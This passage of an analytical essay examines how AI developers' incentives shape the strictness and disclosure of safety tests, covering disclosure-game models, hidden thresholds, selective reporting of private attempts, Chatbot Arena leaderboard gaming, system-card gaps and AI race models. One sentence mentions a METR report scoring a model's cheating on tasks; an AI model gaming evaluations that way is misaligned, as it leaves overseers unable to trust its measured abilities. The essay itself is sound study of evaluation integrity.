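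The price of anarchy is the selection error when developers choose the tests, divided by the error when the judge chooses them. It is about 1.107 compared with the best independent draws and 1.383 compared with the best assigned pair. In other words, leaving the choice to developers produces about 11% more mistakes than the first method and 38% more than the second. Most of the gap with independent draws comes from extreme tests: developers choose thresholds outside the middle half of the range 37% of the time, and the judge's best draws never do. (Banerjee and colleagues also show that taking the hardest tests off the menu helps slightly.)

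The judge does better when developers choose their own tests than when both are given the best common test. This is an argument against a uniform threshold, but only when the goal is to pick the better of two systems. A regulator that wants to know whether each system clears a fixed safety level has no use for two different thresholds. A common test also has practical advantages that the model leaves out, such as being easier to check.

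The analysis extends to a leaderboard, where a judge ranks any number of developers and each developer wants as few rivals as possible above it. The equilibrium mixture stays the same, and the judge still puts 23.1% of pairs in the wrong order. If the judge instead assigns the thresholds, the best choice for three developers is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which misorders 18.3% of pairs. As the number of developers grows, the best assignment approaches an even spread between 1/4 and 3/4, and the price of anarchy falls to 1.107. The problem is much harder if only first place counts, and Banerjee and colleagues left even the three-developer case open.

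### Tests with more than two results

Developers in this model can report only a pass or a fail, whereas a real evaluation can report a score, a success rate for each task or a full set of transcripts. *Competitive Advertising and Pricing* (Hwang, Kim and Boleslavsky, 2022) studies firms that can reveal as much or as little as they like about their products to a buyer who must choose one product. Applied to A and B with equal prices, the paper's theorem gives a unique symmetric equilibrium in which both developers disclose everything, so the judge never picks the worse system.

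Full disclosure is an equilibrium because neither developer can gain by hiding anything when the other reveals its exact quality. Suppose B reveals its quality. If the judge's estimate of A is 0.7, A wins whenever B's quality is below 0.7, which is 70% of the time. A's chance of winning always equals the judge's estimate of A. Those estimates must average 0.5 under any test, so A wins half the time whatever it discloses.

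When A has more than one rival, hiding its quality lowers its chance of winning. Suppose A's quality is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and A can either reveal which or leave the judge with an estimate of 0.7. Against one rival that discloses everything, A wins 70% of the time either way. Against two, A wins 53% of the time if it reveals (the average of 0.5² and 0.9²) and 49% if it hides (0.7²). Against ten, the chances are about 17% and 3%. A middling estimate almost never wins in a large field, so a developer does better by showing the judge its best systems, even though this also exposes its worst.

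Hwang and colleagues express this as a condition on the distribution of quality. Let F(x) be the share of products with quality below x, and n the number of firms. A product of quality x beats n − 1 fully disclosed rivals with probability F(x)^(n−1). Full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when this function is convex, meaning its slope never falls as x rises. Adding firms raises the exponent, which makes the function more convex, so full disclosure always becomes an equilibrium if there are enough firms.

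The number of developers needed for full disclosure depends on the distribution of safety scores. On the rank scale that Banerjee and colleagues use, F(x) = x and two developers are enough. A judge who cares about how safe a system is, and not just which is safer, needs a scale on which differences between scores are meaningful, and good systems may be rare on that scale. Suppose F(x) = √x, so that half of all systems score below 0.25 and about 5% score above 0.9. With two developers, each chooses a test that makes the judge's estimate of its system's score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2/3. About 18% of systems score above 2/3, but the judge never learns this about any of them. Adding a third developer restores full disclosure.

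In another example, quality runs from 0 to 3 and the density of products falls exponentially as quality rises, so good products are rarer still. With three firms, each fully discloses qualities below about 0.36 and blurs everything above that. The cutoff rises to about 1.5 with seven firms and 2.43 with fourteen, and full disclosure requires 22 firms.

Tests with a few grades lie between pass-fail and full disclosure. Banerjee and colleagues found this case difficult to solve, partly because a lower grade on a hard test can beat a top grade on an easy one. For example, B's second grade beats A's top grade if B gives it to systems with quality between 0.7 and 0.95, which average about 0.83, while A gives its top grade to every system above 0.3, for an average of 0.65. Even with only two results, a developer could beat the equilibrium mixture if it could use a test that gives one result to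 a middle band of quality and the other to both extremes.

The range of available tests can therefore determine whether competition produces good information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) show in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition's effect on information is ambiguous in general. Whether an AI developer is closer to pass-fail or to full disclosure depends on what it publishes. A statement that a model stayed below a capability trigger reports a pass, while a release of every score, with the token budget and number of attempts behind it, is much closer to full disclosure.

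### Many rivals when most systems are unsafe

Adding competitors pushes each one towards full disclosure even when quality doesn't vary smoothly. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, prove this for Boleslavsky and Cotton's kind of contest, which has a single symmetric equilibrium for any number of equally matched competitors.

Disclosure can still fall far short of complete. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) sets out Au and Kawai's solution for the case where each system is either good or bad and a judge must pick one. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being safe.

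| Developers | Highest chance of safety that any result implies | Chance that the winner is safe | Chance with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% | 65% |

With two developers, even the best possible test result leaves an 80% chance that the system is unsafe. Full disclosure isn't an equilibrium here because most systems are tied at the bottom. If B disclosed everything, the judge would know 90% of the time that B's system was unsafe. A could win all of those contests without testing, since an untested system has a 10% chance of being safe. On the rank scale, A can't win so easily, because ties almost never happen and only a few of B's systems are near the bottom.

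The winner is more likely to be safe when there are more developers, because a larger field is more likely to contain a safe system and because each developer reveals more. By this measure, a judge who could see how hard each test was would get much better evidence from ten serious AI developers than from two.

The models also assume that one system's quality is independent of another's. AI developers use similar training methods and data, so a flaw in one model may well be present in its rival. Au and Kawai, in *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information*, find that correlation has two opposing effects. The "good-news curse" is that a good result for A makes a strong result for B more likely too, which can weaken A's incentive to disclose. The "underdog handicap" encourages disclosure, and it dominates when the two sides start with different expected qualities and the correlation is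 strong. As the correlation approaches its maximum, both disclose everything.

The model also assumes that the judge can read every result for free. *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* (2025) studies buyers who face a search cost to learn about each product. If searching is free, competition leads firms to disclose everything. If every buyer faces the same positive search cost, firms disclose nothing. A buyer who has examined A's product will accept it even if it is slightly worse than what B seems to offer, because examining B would add another search cost. A can therefore obscure its bad results slightly without losing the buyer, and this reasoning repeats until the disclosure contains no information. A bank that needs weeks of expert time to understand each developer's evaluation is more like these buyers than like Banerjee and colleagues' judge.

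### When the better system is still unsafe

In the pass-fail contest, each developer fails its own test half the time, and the two results are independent, so both fail in a quarter of contests. The judge must still award the prize and gives it to the developer that failed the harder test. As a result, one winner in four has failed its own safety test.

Better tests wouldn't solve this, because the selection error counts only mistakes in ranking. Suppose a system is safe enough to use only if it is in the top tenth. Both systems then fall short 81% of the time, and even a judge who always ranked them correctly would pick an unsafe one in those cases. If half of all systems were safe enough, both would fall short 25% of the time.

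The scale is relative to the current generation of systems. A threshold of 0.5 means the median system, so if every model in the next generation is more dangerous than today's, a test at 0.5 becomes easier to pass in absolute terms. The equilibrium, the selection error and the price of anarchy stay the same.

Letting the judge refuse both systems changes the developers' incentives. In the earlier example of Boleslavsky and Cotton's contest, where the judge could refuse both, the best test results implied an 88% chance of safety, and the judge approved a safe system 48% of the time. If the judge must approve one of them, those figures fall to 60% and 40%. The right to refuse therefore gets more safe systems approved, even though the judge sometimes approves neither. It also has a drawback. Hwang and colleagues show that firms never disclose everything to a buyer who might buy from none of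 them, however many firms compete. The firms blur results around the point where the buyer is barely willing to buy, though this blurring fades as the number of firms grows.

Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues compare the value of the chosen system under full information with its value when developers control disclosure. The ratio of the first to the second, the price of anarchy, is at most four for equally matched developers and one winner. But this guarantee assumes that no winner does harm, which they consider natural for a job candidate. A low price of anarchy therefore also shouldn't reassure a judge who has to choose a winner even when every system might do harm.

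An AI system may well do harm, and this can greatly raise the ratio of the expected value with full information to the expected value in equilibrium. If two developers' systems each have a 10% chance of being safe, and a safe winner is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0, the expected value is 0.19 with full information and 0.133 in equilibrium, a ratio of 1.4. If every winner also does harm worth 0.13, the developers behave as before, because they care only about being chosen, but the values fall to 0.06 and about 0.003, and the ratio rises to 18. With slightly more harm, the equilibrium value approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit.

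Finally, the developers' willingness to use hard tests depends on losing little more than the contract if they fail. In practice, a developer that fails may also have to add safeguards before release, and a published failure could attract a regulator's attention or put off other customers. Banerjee and colleagues don't include such a cost, but it is easy to add to the derivation. If failing costs a fraction k of the value of the prize, the balance between benefit and cost becomes f(θ) × D = R + k, and the same steps give an equilibrium in which developers avoid the hardest tests.

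| Extra cost of failing, as a share of the prize | Average failure rate | Hardest threshold in use | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 23.1% |
| Half | 33% | 0.57 | 23.7% |
| All of it | 25% | 0.43 | 27.3% |

If the penalty for a failure equals the value of the contract, no developer uses a test as hard as the median, and the judge makes more mistakes than if it gave both developers the median test. A penalty meant to keep unsafe systems off the market can thus push developers towards easier tests if they can still choose their own thresholds.

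## When the judge cannot see how hard the test was

So far the bank could see both thresholds and check that each developer followed its announced procedure. Suppose it now sees only "passed" or "failed". Nothing else changes. A and B still compete for one contract, tests are free, and each developer fixes its threshold before it knows how good its system is. Banerjee and colleagues don't analyse this version, so the calculations below are a worked illustration, not a published theorem.

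### Why the easiest test wins

The bank still prefers a pass to a fail, because a pass never lowers its estimate of a system. If both systems pass or both fail, it has no other information to compare them and chooses at random.

A wins outright when it passes and B fails, which happens with probability (1 − θ)θ′. The results match with probability (1 − θ)(1 − θ′) + θθ′, and A wins half of those contests. When we add the two parts together, the θθ′ terms cancel, leaving

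A's chance of winning = ½ + (θ′ − θ)/2.

Lowering its threshold by 10 percentage points raises A's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, whatever B does. The table compares the two versions of the contest when B's threshold is 0.5.

| A's threshold | A's chance if the bank sees thresholds | A's chance if it sees only results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.51 | 74.5% | 49.5% |
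| 0.75 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

Both developers therefore choose a threshold of 0. Every system passes, and the bank picks the worse one half the time, as it would with no tests. The bank bears the whole loss, since each developer still wins half the contracts.

A reputation for strictness wouldn't keep A's test strict. Suppose the bank believes that A's test is harder and gives A the contract whenever the results match. A then loses only when it fails and B passes, so it can improve its chances by secretly making its test easier. A bank that understands this has no reason to keep believing that A's test is harder.

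### If the judge sometimes finds out

Now let the bank learn both thresholds with probability v, perhaps from a leak or an occasional audit, and neither threshold otherwise. Suppose both developers start with the easiest test and A moves to a slightly harder one. B always passes, so A has to pass to have any chance. If the bank knows the thresholds, A's pass beats B's. If it doesn't, the bank tosses a coin. A's chance of winning is therefore

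(1 − θ)(1 + v)/2,

which is more than half whenever θ is below v/(1 + v). With v at 10%, a threshold of 0.01 gives A a 54.5% chance. Two trivial tests are thus no longer an equilibrium, however small v is, as long as it isn't zero.

To find out how hard the tests become, we can adapt the balance of benefit and cost from the contest with visible thresholds. There, f was the density of the rival's choices, D the chance that the results match, and R the cost of failing slightly more often. A harder test now brings a benefit only when the bank sees the thresholds, while failing more often hurts A either way. When thresholds are hidden, each extra point of failure costs A half a point. The new balance is

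v × f(θ) × D = v × R + (1 − v)/2.

Dividing by v gives f(θ) × D = R + (1 − v)/(2v). This is the equation for a contest in which failure carries a penalty of (1 − v)/(2v) times the prize, so hiding the thresholds affects developers' choices in the same way as that penalty would. In equilibrium, the easiest test must win half the time, as before, which fixes the average threshold at v/(1 + v).

| Chance that the bank learns the thresholds | Average failure rate | Hardest threshold in use | Selection error |
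|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.17 | 42% |
| 25% | 20% | 0.35 | 34% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.57 | 27% |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 23% |

A small risk of exposure rules out two trivial tests but doesn't produce strict ones. At a 10% risk, developers choose tests that 91% of systems pass on average, and the bank does only a little better than a coin toss. The bank gets most of the benefit of full visibility if it learns the thresholds half the time.

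The illustration also doesn't show that secrecy would last. If B uses the easiest test and A can prove that its own threshold is 0.01, A wins 99% of the time. B would then want to prove something about its own test, which would return both developers to the contest with visible thresholds. Developers that keep their testing conditions private presumably either can't prove them easily or don't expect safety evidence to decide who gets the contract. Some details of biological tests are also too sensitive to publish.

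That contest returns only if the bank can see how hard a test is overall. If A publishes its trigger level but not its token budget, it can announce a stricter trigger and cut the budget until its model passes as often as before.

### When a developer can hide a failure

A developer may be able to conceal both a bad result and the test that produced it. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who picks a test in private and may end up with no usable result, for example because the test wasn't finished before the sale. Buyers can't verify that a seller has no result, so a seller who fails can claim to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result.

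The model has a single seller, who at first knows no more about the quality of its asset than buyers do. Buyers pay the asset's expected value given what they have learned. The "silence price" is what they pay if the seller discloses nothing.

DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the seller chooses the test and disclosure rule with the lowest possible silence price. Suppose buyers expect one test, but a second test has a lower silence price. The seller could secretly take the second test, disclose good results, and stay silent about bad ones. When it stayed silent, buyers would still pay the first test's higher silence price because they would think it had taken that test. This deception fails only when buyers expect the test with the lowest silence price.

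The seller therefore sets its pass mark exactly at the price it would receive if it disclosed nothing. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a quarter of all tests give no result for reasons unrelated to quality, the pass mark is 1/3. Half of all sellers pass and receive 2/3. The other half disclose nothing and receive 1/3, and half of these silent sellers are hiding a failed test.

On average, sellers receive 0.5, the same as if nobody had tested. They test anyway, and would pay a moderate fee for it, because buyers who expect a test will pay only 1/3 to a seller who shows no result. If only 1% of tests gave no result, buyers would be more suspicious of a seller who showed none, and the pass mark would fall to about 0.09.

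The chosen test is easy but, unlike the one in the bank's contest, it is still informative, because a seller who discloses a pass also reveals which test it passed. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers prefer more accurate and more reliable tests, other things being equal. But sellers gain nothing from finer distinctions among results they would disclose anyway, so simple pass-fail tests are likely to become standard if they cost less.

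A regulator that wanted prices to reflect true quality would set a higher pass mark. In the example, a system just above 1/3 passes and sells for 2/3, but its quality is much closer to the silence price, so failing it would make its price more accurate. The best pass mark here is about 0.58, which reduces the average squared pricing error by about a fifth. If the regulator makes this the minimum, sellers choose exactly that mark.

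Minimum standards can also save money. DeMarzo and colleagues show that when testing costs some sellers more than others, a standard somewhat above the sellers' own choice gives buyers better information and reduces total spending on tests, because fewer sellers take one. For AI, fewer tests may be a loss, because a developer can learn about dangers from a test it never publishes, whereas the seller in the model uses a test only to impress buyers.

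In an extension, the seller has some private information about quality before it picks a test. Sellers with favorable information then choose harder tests to set themselves apart, while those with unfavorable information choose as before. An AI developer that trusts its model could also choose a harder test for this reason, provided customers can see what the test involved once the developer discloses the result.

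### Several private attempts

Even a strict, published threshold gives little protection if a developer can try repeatedly and report only a success. Suppose 80% of systems fail the threshold. If A builds five variants of independent quality and tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, compared with 20% for a single attempt. If B uses the same threshold but tries only once, and the bank doesn't know about A's extra attempts, A wins the contract 74% of the time.

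How much this misleads the bank depends on why one attempt passed and another failed. If the test is accurate and the five variants really differ, the one that passed belongs in the top fifth, so the bank is right about A's system. It may still be wrong about how easily A could build another like it.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the developer runs a noisy test several times on one system and reports only a pass. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and a single run passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If the developer runs the test once, a system that passes has an 80% chance of being safe. If the developer makes five independent runs and reports only a pass, that chance drops to 60%, because nearly every safe system and two-thirds of unsafe ones will pass at least once.

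### Evidence from a public leaderboard

Private attempts are hard to observe, but researchers have measured them on Chatbot Arena, a website since renamed Arena. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a public ranking, which reflects how much people like a model's answers rather than how safe the model is.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of 2 million of these head-to-head battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled battles in early 2025 to count unreleased models that companies were testing under private names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and the team found none from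 academic labs. A company could release its best-scoring variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The team also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

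Arena disputed much of this. It replied that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. In its own simulation, picking the best of 50 entries after 3,000 votes each raised the score by only about 11 points, and the gain faded as new votes came in. Arena nevertheless promised that, if more than ten models had been in testing at once, it would mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

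In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the simulation doesn't distinguish between choosing a better variant and choosing a lucky one. This is the same distinction as between five different variants and five noisy runs. Arena considers it part of a benchmark's job to help developers find their best model. It has a good case about luck, because a score based only on votes cast after release can't benefit from lucky votes before it.

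Fresh votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one customers get. Arena said that Meta's ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version separately and changed its policies. The equivalent in a safety test would be to evaluate one version of a model and release another.

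Later research found that a developer can benefit from extra attempts even when they are public. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that under Arena's scoring method, a developer with a competitive model can gain by entering an identical copy, given enough models and votes. This works because each copy gets its own random set of votes and the developer cares mainly about its best rank. In simulations based on Arena's scores on 1 January 2026, adding a single copy raised some models seven or more places. Scores near the top are close together, with the first-ranked model beating the twentieth only 58% of the time.

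Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models before seeing the votes. The site would then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model its developer had ranked above it. If A enters two copies and ranks copy 1 first, a lucky score for copy 2 no longer helps, because copy 2 can't finish ahead of copy 1. With enough votes, the benefit from entering copies almost disappears.

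Attempts with closely related variants help less than the 67% calculation suggests. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) took Meta's 27 variants as a reference point and calculated how many independent attempts would require the same statistical correction. The answer ranged from 5 to 19, depending on how similar they assumed the variants' scores to be. Outsiders can't calculate a single figure because they don't know how many hidden variants there are or how similar they are.

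Yang and Chen also checked another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, for 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases the difference was too small to be statistically reliable even if the developer had tested only one model. Hidden attempts matter most for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve the problem, according to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), because the top scores on a private benchmark also tend to include some luck.

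All this evidence concerns capability rankings. It shows that large developers test many variants when a ranking matters to them, but not that they pick among safety results in the same way. A high leaderboard score wins customers directly. A worrying safety result may give a developer reasons to act that a low popularity score wouldn't.

### What system cards reveal about difficulty

Customers and the public learn about AI safety tests mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. To judge how strict a test was, a reader would need to know the testing conditions and the trigger level, and would need evidence that the developer set both before seeing the results.

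*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for what such reports should contain when they cover tests of chemical and biological abilities. It lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

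Of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' summary, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met by any. No report gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether the developer set its threshold before or after seeing the score. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so others were probably less informative.

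OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real increase in a dangerous ability.

OpenAI's report named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. For another biology test, OpenAI explained that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. So the virology case isn't evidence of deliberate leniency. Readers could see which format OpenAI had used, but they would have needed results from the harder version to know how much the format mattered.

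These reports came out before the STREAM standard, and reporting may have improved since, but broader data still show large gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

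Reuel and colleagues' data cover benchmarks of all kinds, so they are only indirect evidence about safety tests. The database may also lack some settings that developers published elsewhere. Still, the data show that results can rarely be compared, because 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported results, 52% of the groups of results contained differences above the study's 5% threshold.

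OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 shows which of OpenAI's risk levels the models reached. METR's separate report on GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful for judging how hard the tests were, because it gives three estimates of the model's time horizon that show how much the result depends on the rule for scoring cheating.

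## When testing costs time and the harm falls on everyone

An easy test that nobody can inspect helps a developer because its system passes more often and the developer finishes testing sooner. In the contests so far, tests took no time, and an unsafe system hurt only the judge who chose it. In this section, a stricter test delays release, and an accident hurts both developers and the public, whoever caused it.

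### A worked illustration

The following example is an illustration, not a published model. A and B each choose a stringency t between 0 (no test) and 1 (a test thorough enough to rule out an accident). A's chance of winning is

½ + k(t_B − t_A),

where k measures how much a delay hurts. With k = 0.5, this matches the formula for the contest in which the bank saw only passes and fails. A strict test cost A that contract because A failed it more often. Here it costs A the prize because B releases first.

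The winner receives a prize V, and its system causes an accident with probability (1 − t)², where t is the stringency of its test. A stringency of 0.5 leaves a 25% chance of an accident, and 0.75 leaves about 6%. An accident does damage L, and each developer bears a share s of it, no matter whose system caused it.

Suppose both developers are at the same t, and A makes its test stricter by a tiny amount d. A's chance of winning falls by k × d, which costs it kV × d in expected prize money. (The change in who wins doesn't affect the expected harm, because B's system is as dangerous as A's.) In return, A's own system becomes safer. If A wins, which happens half the time, the chance of an accident is lower by 2(1 − t)d, so A saves sL(1 − t) × d on average. In equilibrium the cost equals the saving, so kV = sL(1 − t), and

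t = 1 − kV/(sL).

If the formula gives a negative number, both developers choose t = 0. The table uses k = 0.5, V = 1 and L = 4.

| Share of the harm each developer bears | Stringency chosen | Chance of an accident | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 6% | 0.375 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 12.5% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

In the top row, the two developers bear all the harm between them, and they still don't choose the strictest test. If they could decide together, they would set t = 1 and each expect 0.5, because one of them gets the prize however long the tests take. The contest alone therefore makes tests more lenient than the developers themselves would like.

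In the other rows, outsiders bear half or three-quarters of the harm, and the tests get easier. Each developer also ends up worse off, although it bears less of the harm from any accident. Halving the developers' share of the harm from 50% to 25% quadruples the chance of an accident, so each developer's expected loss doubles.

These stringencies depend on the loser suffering the harm too. If only the developer that released the system bore the share s, the three stringencies would be about 0.78, 0.59 and 0.27. A developer would then lose less by delaying, because losing the race would spare it the harm from an accident.

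k is a net figure, so it is smaller if customers can see how strict a test was and reward strictness, as the bank did when it could see both thresholds. At k = 0, a developer loses nothing by testing thoroughly, and both developers choose the strictest test.

### Releasing now or waiting for the test

The idea of a race in which AI developers trade safety for speed goes back to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In their model, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), developers decide once how much safety to sacrifice, so they cannot watch each other and adjust.

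Economists published several more detailed models in 2026, and in most of them developers choose only how fast to go or how to divide resources between speed and safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes a test with fixed accuracy, so a developer chooses whether to wait for the test but not how strict to make it.

The model has two periods. A developer can release its system in the first period or spend that period on a beta test, a trial before public release. A safe system always passes the test, and an unsafe one fails with a set probability. Releasing a system also reveals whether it is safe, and a developer withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. A developer that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

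Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. With the whole market, a safe system earns its developer 1 per period and an unsafe one costs it 1. The test catches every unsafe system, and a developer that releases first keeps 80% of the market. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give A these expected profits:

| | If the two systems' flaws are independent | If both systems are safe or both unsafe |
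|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 0.349 | 0.225 |
| A releases at once, B waits | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| A waits, B releases at once | 0.288 | 0.090 |
| Both release at once | 0.299 | 0.175 |

The developers earn the most in total when both wait, because an untested system loses 0.1 on average in the first period and they learn nothing from early release that they would not learn from the test.

If flaws are independent, A does best by matching its rival, whether the rival waits or releases at once. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both developers wait and a worse one where both release at once. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse one to fear of missing out, since each developer rushes only because it expects the other to.

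If the systems share their flaws, each developer does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both release and each earns 0.175 instead of 0.225. A head start helps only when both systems are safe, because if only one is safe, it gets the whole market anyway. Shared flaws make it more likely that both are safe if one is. Rival AI systems may well have flaws in common, so this case may be closer to reality than the one with independent flaws.

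Competition can also make developers wait longer than is best for them jointly. Consider an example where the flaws are still shared, but the first developer to release holds only 60% of the market, the chance of an unsafe system is 59%, and the test catches only 80% of unsafe systems. If both developers wait, each expects a profit of 0.099. If A releases alone, both learn whether their systems are safe, but only A takes the risk, so A expects 0.066 and B expects 0.164. Both therefore wait, although their combined profit would rise from 0.198 to 0.230 if one of them released.

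This analysis counts only the developers' profits. When harm to the public is very large and the two periods matter about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if both developers wait. A developer that waits to learn from its rival's release may therefore benefit the public.

As systems become more likely to be unsafe, the problem generally shifts from rushing to waiting too long. With the payoffs used here, neither developer releases early once the chance that a system is unsafe exceeds about 73%.

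Choi and colleagues find that the rush to release is usually most likely at intermediate levels of test accuracy. With a poor test, early release may be the best plan even for the two developers together, because that is how they learn. A better test makes waiting more attractive to the pair, but the prospect of a larger market share can still tempt each to release early.

### More developers in the race

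In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and vary the number of developers. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the developer down. The model doesn't include safety tests, but running a thorough one would count as putting resources into safety.

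When the same resources are spread over more developers, they spend a larger share on speed, and there is a greater risk of catastrophe when one reaches AGI. Beyond a critical number, developers keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had raced.

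For example, suppose three developers race for a prize worth 1, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 5. Each expects to win a third of a prize and lose 1 to catastrophe, for a net payoff of −0.67. If dropping out would not make the race any safer, a developer that dropped out would expect −1, so it stays in.

More resources per developer always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of developers is above or below the critical number. According to the University of Chicago, extra resources may improve safety when there are few developers, because each can then do more safety work while also developing faster. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few developers.

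### Separating the prize from the shared danger

In the illustration's formula, a large prize for speed (kV) and a small share of the harm (s) both lower stringency. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, so they compete only on speed. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three businesses. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize by 2.5.

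| | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all, set to maximise their joint payoff | 0.06% | 6% |

When the developers race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under the common rule.

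Removing the prize for speed first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing it after the developers already count all the danger they add closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A racing developer counts only a third of the danger from its own research, which triples the weight of everything it gains from speed, including the prize. In the illustration, dividing kV by s has the same effect.

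These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, and sets the prize's sensitivity to speed to produce that result. The prize's large role is therefore partly due to this assumption.

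When the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap if this is done first and 20% if it is done second. If that chance is below about 12%, no sensitivity to speed can produce the assumed race. Gan reports median estimates of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, although the model's figure should be higher because it assumes development at full speed.

The model shows how a race can weaken a safety requirement, though it doesn't include a test. If all developers have to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they raise the share they devote to capabilities from 50% to 75%, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if they also followed a common rule on speed.

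Restraint by a single developer has a limited effect. If one slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut capability spending from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect rivals to slow down when one developer credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, though, if the prize is small enough, rivals speed up when one developer slows down slightly.

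Gan agrees that a larger field is more dangerous. If the total danger at a given speed stays the same as developers join, capability spending rises from 11% with two developers to 50% with three and 95% with four. But if each new developer adds its own danger, spending can fall as the field grows, even though the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

### Stopping when a rival might continue

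A strict test is useful only if the developer is willing to stop when its system fails the test. Fudenberg and Koh study the decision to stop in *Racing to Ruin*, without modelling a test. In their model, two developers know how dangerous further progress would be. Each can stop for good and keep earning from what it has built. The danger lasts until both have stopped, and a disaster would end both companies' profits.

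If each developer can immediately see when the other stops, neither advances its technology beyond a fixed ceiling. A developer at the ceiling would stop if its rival's technology stayed at its current level, and it knows that the rival will see it stop and stop too.

Competition can still raise that ceiling substantially. In one version of the example, progress raises a developer's profits at a rate of 30% on its own and another 50% by taking customers from an evenly matched rival. This puts the ceiling at a disaster rate of 80%, compared with 30% without competition for customers.

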